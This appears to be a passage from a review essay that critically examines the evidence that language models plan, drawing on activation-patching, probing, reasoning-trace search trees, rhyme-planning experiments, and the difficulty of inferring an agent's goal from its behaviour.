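Arghal and colleagues also ran a preliminary test of guidance. They moved the agent or the goal so that the old and new grids required different moves, then copied activations from one run into the other. Copying a single layer never changed the model's move in 456 attempts, even at the positions where the probes had worked. Copying all the layers changed the move, but only at the grid tokens or the token just before the answer. When both grids required the same move, copying left it unchanged in all 144 attempts.

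The successful swaps are weak evidence about whether the model holds a plan, because replacing every layer at the grid's tokens is close to giving the model a different grid, and replacing every layer just before the answer copies a decision the other run has already made. The failed swaps don't rule out a plan either. After a swap just before the reasoning, for example, the model can still attend to the original grid while it reasons. Arghal and colleagues do not settle the causal question. Their decoders establish that the activations contain rough information about the agent's position, the goal's position and the next move, but not that the activations contain a route.

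### Search trees from written reasoning

Reasoning models also write out their deliberations, and researchers can have another language model turn this text into a search tree. *Extracting Search Trees from LLM Reasoning Traces Reveals Myopic Planning* (2026) does this for four-in-a-row, a game in which players try to line up four pieces on a four-by-nine board. Chen, Li and colleagues collected 9,696 deliberations from 14 models from 2025 or earlier and had GPT-5 transcribe each one as a nested list. A list might contain two candidate moves, with the opponent's possible replies nested under the first.

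They then asked which use of the tree best predicts the chosen move. A myopic player rates each position directly after its own move and ignores the rest of the tree. A full-tree player assumes that the opponent will choose the most damaging reply, and picks the move with the best outcome under that assumption. The myopic rule predicted the choices better for every model they fitted. In the turns where exactly one rule was right, it was the myopic rule 1,236 times and the full-tree rule 512 times. They also fitted a mixed rule with a parameter γ that runs from 0 (myopic) to 1 (full-tree), and γ was close to zero for every model. With a more general way of rating positions, γ was zero for ten of the 13 models but reached 0.44 for one.

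The comparison may be unfair to the full-tree rule. The trees contain only the replies that a model wrote down. A candidate with replies gets the rating of its worst reply, while a candidate with none keeps its first rating. If models write out more replies for the moves they like best, as seems likely, the full-tree rule will tend to lower the ratings of the moves they choose. Chen and colleagues checked that their method can recover either rule from simulated choices, but the simulated players made those choices by applying the rules to the same incomplete trees.

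Chen and colleagues also deleted parts of the written deliberation in three models and let each model choose again. Deleting everything about the chosen move changed the choice in 32 to 60 percent of turns, while deleting the largest branch about another move changed it in at most 1.2 percent, so the written reasoning does influence the choice. When they restored only the paragraphs that considered no moves beyond the model's own first one, the choice changed in 2.5 to 4.5 percent of turns. Restoring paragraphs about the opponent's replies made little further difference. They conclude that the models write out deeper lookahead but don't act on it.

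This result has a gap because the restored paragraphs can contain conclusions drawn from the deleted ones. A model might work through three replies and then write that (2,4) is the strongest move. That sentence mentions only the model's own move, so it counts as shallow, although deeper search produced it. A stronger test would rewrite the deeper lines of play so that they end in defeat, delete the conclusions that followed, and check whether the model chooses a different move.

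### What a nested list leaves out

Chen and colleagues checked GPT-5's transcriptions against trees that a person had drawn from 140 deliberations. The average similarity was 0.956 on a scale from 0 to 1. Three quarters of the trees matched exactly, and the maximum depth matched in 98.6 percent. GPT-5 follows the transcription rules well, but this check can't show whether the rules suit the reasoning, because the human trees have the same form.

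The instructions to GPT-5 can make the trees broader and shallower than the plans they record. If a model writes that it could fill (2,1), (2,2) and (2,3), GPT-5 must record three alternative first moves, even if the model meant to play them in sequence to build a row. Similarly, if the opponent needs three more squares to complete a column, the tree lists them as three alternative replies.

This matters for two of the main findings. The first is that the models' deepest lines averaged only 1.8 moves, compared with four to six for people, though earlier researchers inferred the human figure from people's choices by a different method. The second is that breadth predicts how often a model wins, and depth doesn't improve the prediction once breadth is taken into account.

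The list also has no place for verdicts such as "this loses", so Chen and colleagues had to supply their own ratings of each position. It merges repeated visits to the same move, so it doesn't show when a model abandoned an idea and came back to it. When two orders of play lead to the same position, that position appears twice, since a tree can't join branches. An intention that holds whatever the opponent does, such as keeping control of the centre, doesn't appear.

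*TsuGO* (Bai, Ma and colleagues, 2026) uses a richer format for problems from the board game Go in which a player must save or capture a group of stones. Its trees record when the model considered each move, when it went back to an earlier candidate, and whether it evaluated a line as won, lost or undecided. Two experts checked trees from 300 problems and agreed with 93 to 98 percent of the extraction.

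The software makes all of these trees well formed, even when the text rambles. It requires every branch to begin with a move and end with a verdict, and it adds "undetermined" if the model never gave one. For models whose makers publish only summaries of their reasoning, the tree describes the summary, so Bai and colleagues warn against comparing measures of length between these models and the others.

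The content and order of the model's search are more informative. Bai and colleagues score search efficiency by combining three measures: how little effort goes into wrong candidates, whether the right move is the first candidate, and how early that move appears. A model that retrieved the answer from memory and listed no other move would also do well on all three, so the score needs to be read alongside the number of branches.

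### Planners that know more than their probabilities show

A model can also produce correct plans when its internal knowledge does not match its output probabilities. In *A Close Look At World Model Recovery in Supervised Fine-Tuned LLM Planners*, Emami, Qiang and Graf (2026) trained Gemma 2 9B to solve two classic planning problems, stacking blocks and delivering packages by plane. They stopped each plan at a random step, added every possible next action in turn, and trained probes to tell from the activations whether the rules allowed that action.

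The probes were almost always right. Probes for facts about the current state were less consistent. They were perfect at detecting whether the robot arm was empty, but poor at detecting which block was on top of which. That makes it hard to claim that the activations contain a complete, linearly readable model of the situation.

Emami and colleagues also checked whether the models gave every allowed action a higher probability than every forbidden one. The results depended heavily on the training plans:

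| Training plans, block stacking | Plans that reach the goal | Steps where all allowed actions rank above all forbidden ones |
|---|---|---|
| Random allowed actions | 97% | 80% |
| Random, without returning to earlier states | 99% | 36% |
| Shortest plans | 100% | 9% |

The best planner was therefore the worst at ranking the actions, although a probe could read from its activations which ones were allowed. This isn't necessarily a defect, because training only on the shortest plans doesn't teach a model to give much probability to an action that is allowed but useless. Still, neither the probes nor the ranking would have shown which model planned best.

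The probes still worked well on problems with six to ten blocks, more than in training. But the model trained on random actions reached none of the goals, and the one trained on the shortest plans reached 59 percent with six blocks and 6 percent with ten. Representing which actions are allowed is therefore not enough to produce a plan. Emami and colleagues did not alter the activations, so their results don't show whether the models use this information when they succeed.

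### Rhymes chosen in advance

The best evidence that a language model plans comes from poetry. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and the model continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The researchers broke the model's activations down into features, much as a sparse autoencoder does, and found that features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line.

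The researchers then changed these features, inserting "rabbit" or "green" at the line break in 25 other poems. The next line ended in the inserted word 70 percent of the time. In the carrot poem, this kind of change had an effect only at the line break. The insertions also changed the words leading up to the rhyme. After a line about moonlight, inserting "green" led the model to write about a verdant meadow, which sets up the rhyme. This is evidence that the features guide what the model writes as well as predict it. The researchers found features for planned words in only about half the poems they studied, so the model may not always plan, or their method may miss some plans.

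Hanna and Ameisen turned this into a stricter definition with two conditions. The first, forward planning, is that a representation of a future word causes the model to produce that word later. The second, backward planning, is that the representation also causes the model to write words that prepare for that word. In "The capital of Texas is Austin", a model may represent "Austin" as soon as it reads "Texas", and this may cause it to write "Austin". But it would have written "is" without that representation, so this is only forward planning.

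Researchers found backward planning over very short distances in Qwen-3 14B. To complete "Someone who handles financial records is" with "an accountant", the model has to produce "an" before "accountant". Removing features for the planned word made "an" less likely. When a model had failed to write "an", making those features five times as strong raised the probability of "an", while strengthening random features didn't help.

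In an experiment with rhyming couplets, researchers replaced the features for the rhyme at the end of the first line. The larger models then used the new rhyme about 40 percent of the time. The words before the rhyme also changed, but with the new features still in place, the models were just as likely to produce the new rhyme after their original words as after the altered ones. A change in the earlier words is therefore not enough to establish backward planning, because the new words also have to make the planned ending more likely.

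Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, tested whether models use the rhyme information at the line break. Probes could read the coming rhyme there in the largest models of three families. Ma and Rui then copied activations from a couplet with a different rhyme, either at the line break or at the last word of the first line. In Gemma-3-27B, copying one middle layer at the line break switched the rhyme in 63 percent of samples (95 percent interval, 48 to 78). In Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B, copying activations had almost no effect at the line break but worked well at the last word of the first line.

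In those two models, the next line evidently depends on the rhyming word itself, not on a copy of it at the line break. They can attend to "fright" when a rhyme is due and write "night" without having chosen a word in advance. All three models rhyme and pass the probe test, and only the intervention shows the difference.

Even Gemma may move only the required sound to the line break. Ma and Rui traced most of the effect to five attention heads that copy information from the rhyming word. They did not test whether the model then prepares for a particular word, so their result supports forward planning at most. Their evidence comes from only five pairs of prompts, with 20 samples each.

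Copying a whole activation also copies whatever else it contains about the other line. *What's the plan?* (2026) avoids much of this by averaging activations over many first lines with the same rhyme and using the averages to steer the model. Averaging largely cancels the meanings of individual lines and leaves what they share. Ma and Rui repeated their test with this kind of steering and got the same result for all three models.

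### Why behaviour leaves the goal open

Even if a model follows a plan, its goal may be unclear. Suppose an agent reaches the exit of every maze by the shortest route. It may want to reach the exit and choose its moves well, want to avoid the exit and always choose the worst move for doing so, or want nothing and follow a fixed rule for each position. All three kinds of agent would make the same moves in every maze, including untried ones, so observers can't tell them apart by watching for longer.

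Behaviour π depends on a goal R and on a planner p, the process that turns goals into actions, so that p(R) = π. With a second planner q, defined by q(R) = p(−R), the opposite goal explains the behaviour equally well, since q(−R) = p(R) = π. Armstrong and Mindermann made this argument in 2018 and added that preferring the simplest explanation doesn't solve the problem, because reversing both the goal and the planner makes the explanation hardly more complicated, and an explanation with no goal may be even simpler.

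People avoid this problem in everyday life by assuming that others are roughly competent. This assumption rules out the agent that always does the opposite of what it wants, but observed behaviour can't establish it. If the assumption is wrong, the inferred goal may be wrong too. Arghal and colleagues cite Skalse and Abate's 2023 work on this danger. They also cite a more hopeful result by Amin and Singh, who showed that experiments on behaviour can identify a goal if the agent pursues it perfectly in every environment and the observer can design those environments. Arghal and colleagues think these conditions are unlikely to hold for language model agents.

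A competent agent's behavior can be consistent with several goals. "Reach the exit", "reach the letter G" and "do what the prompt asks" all lead to the same moves in an ordinary grid. Arghal and colleagues reflected and rotated their grids and found no significant change in performance. The agent therefore doesn't depend on a particular layout, but an agent with any of these three goals would pass that test.

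Another of their experiments shows how hard it is to interpret a deviation. They put a key in some grids that had no door to unlock. The agent still picked it up in 17 percent of runs, and 75 percent of its non-optimal moves were towards the key. They suspect that the model associates keys with progress in games. It might value keys for their own sake, move towards them out of habit, or mistakenly believe that the key is needed, since the prompt explained how keys and doors work. Each of these can produce the same detour, but they have different implications for safety.

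Activations could help to separate them, for instance if a probe showed that the agent expected a door. But a probe's label can make the evidence look stronger than it is. The "goal" in the decoded maps is the square marked G in the prompt, and a model would need to represent that square even if it were told to avoid it. Researchers could run the same grids with that instruction. If the probe still located G just as accurately, it would be decoding the layout of the map, and researchers would have to look elsewhere in the activations for whatever changed between approaching the square and avoiding it.
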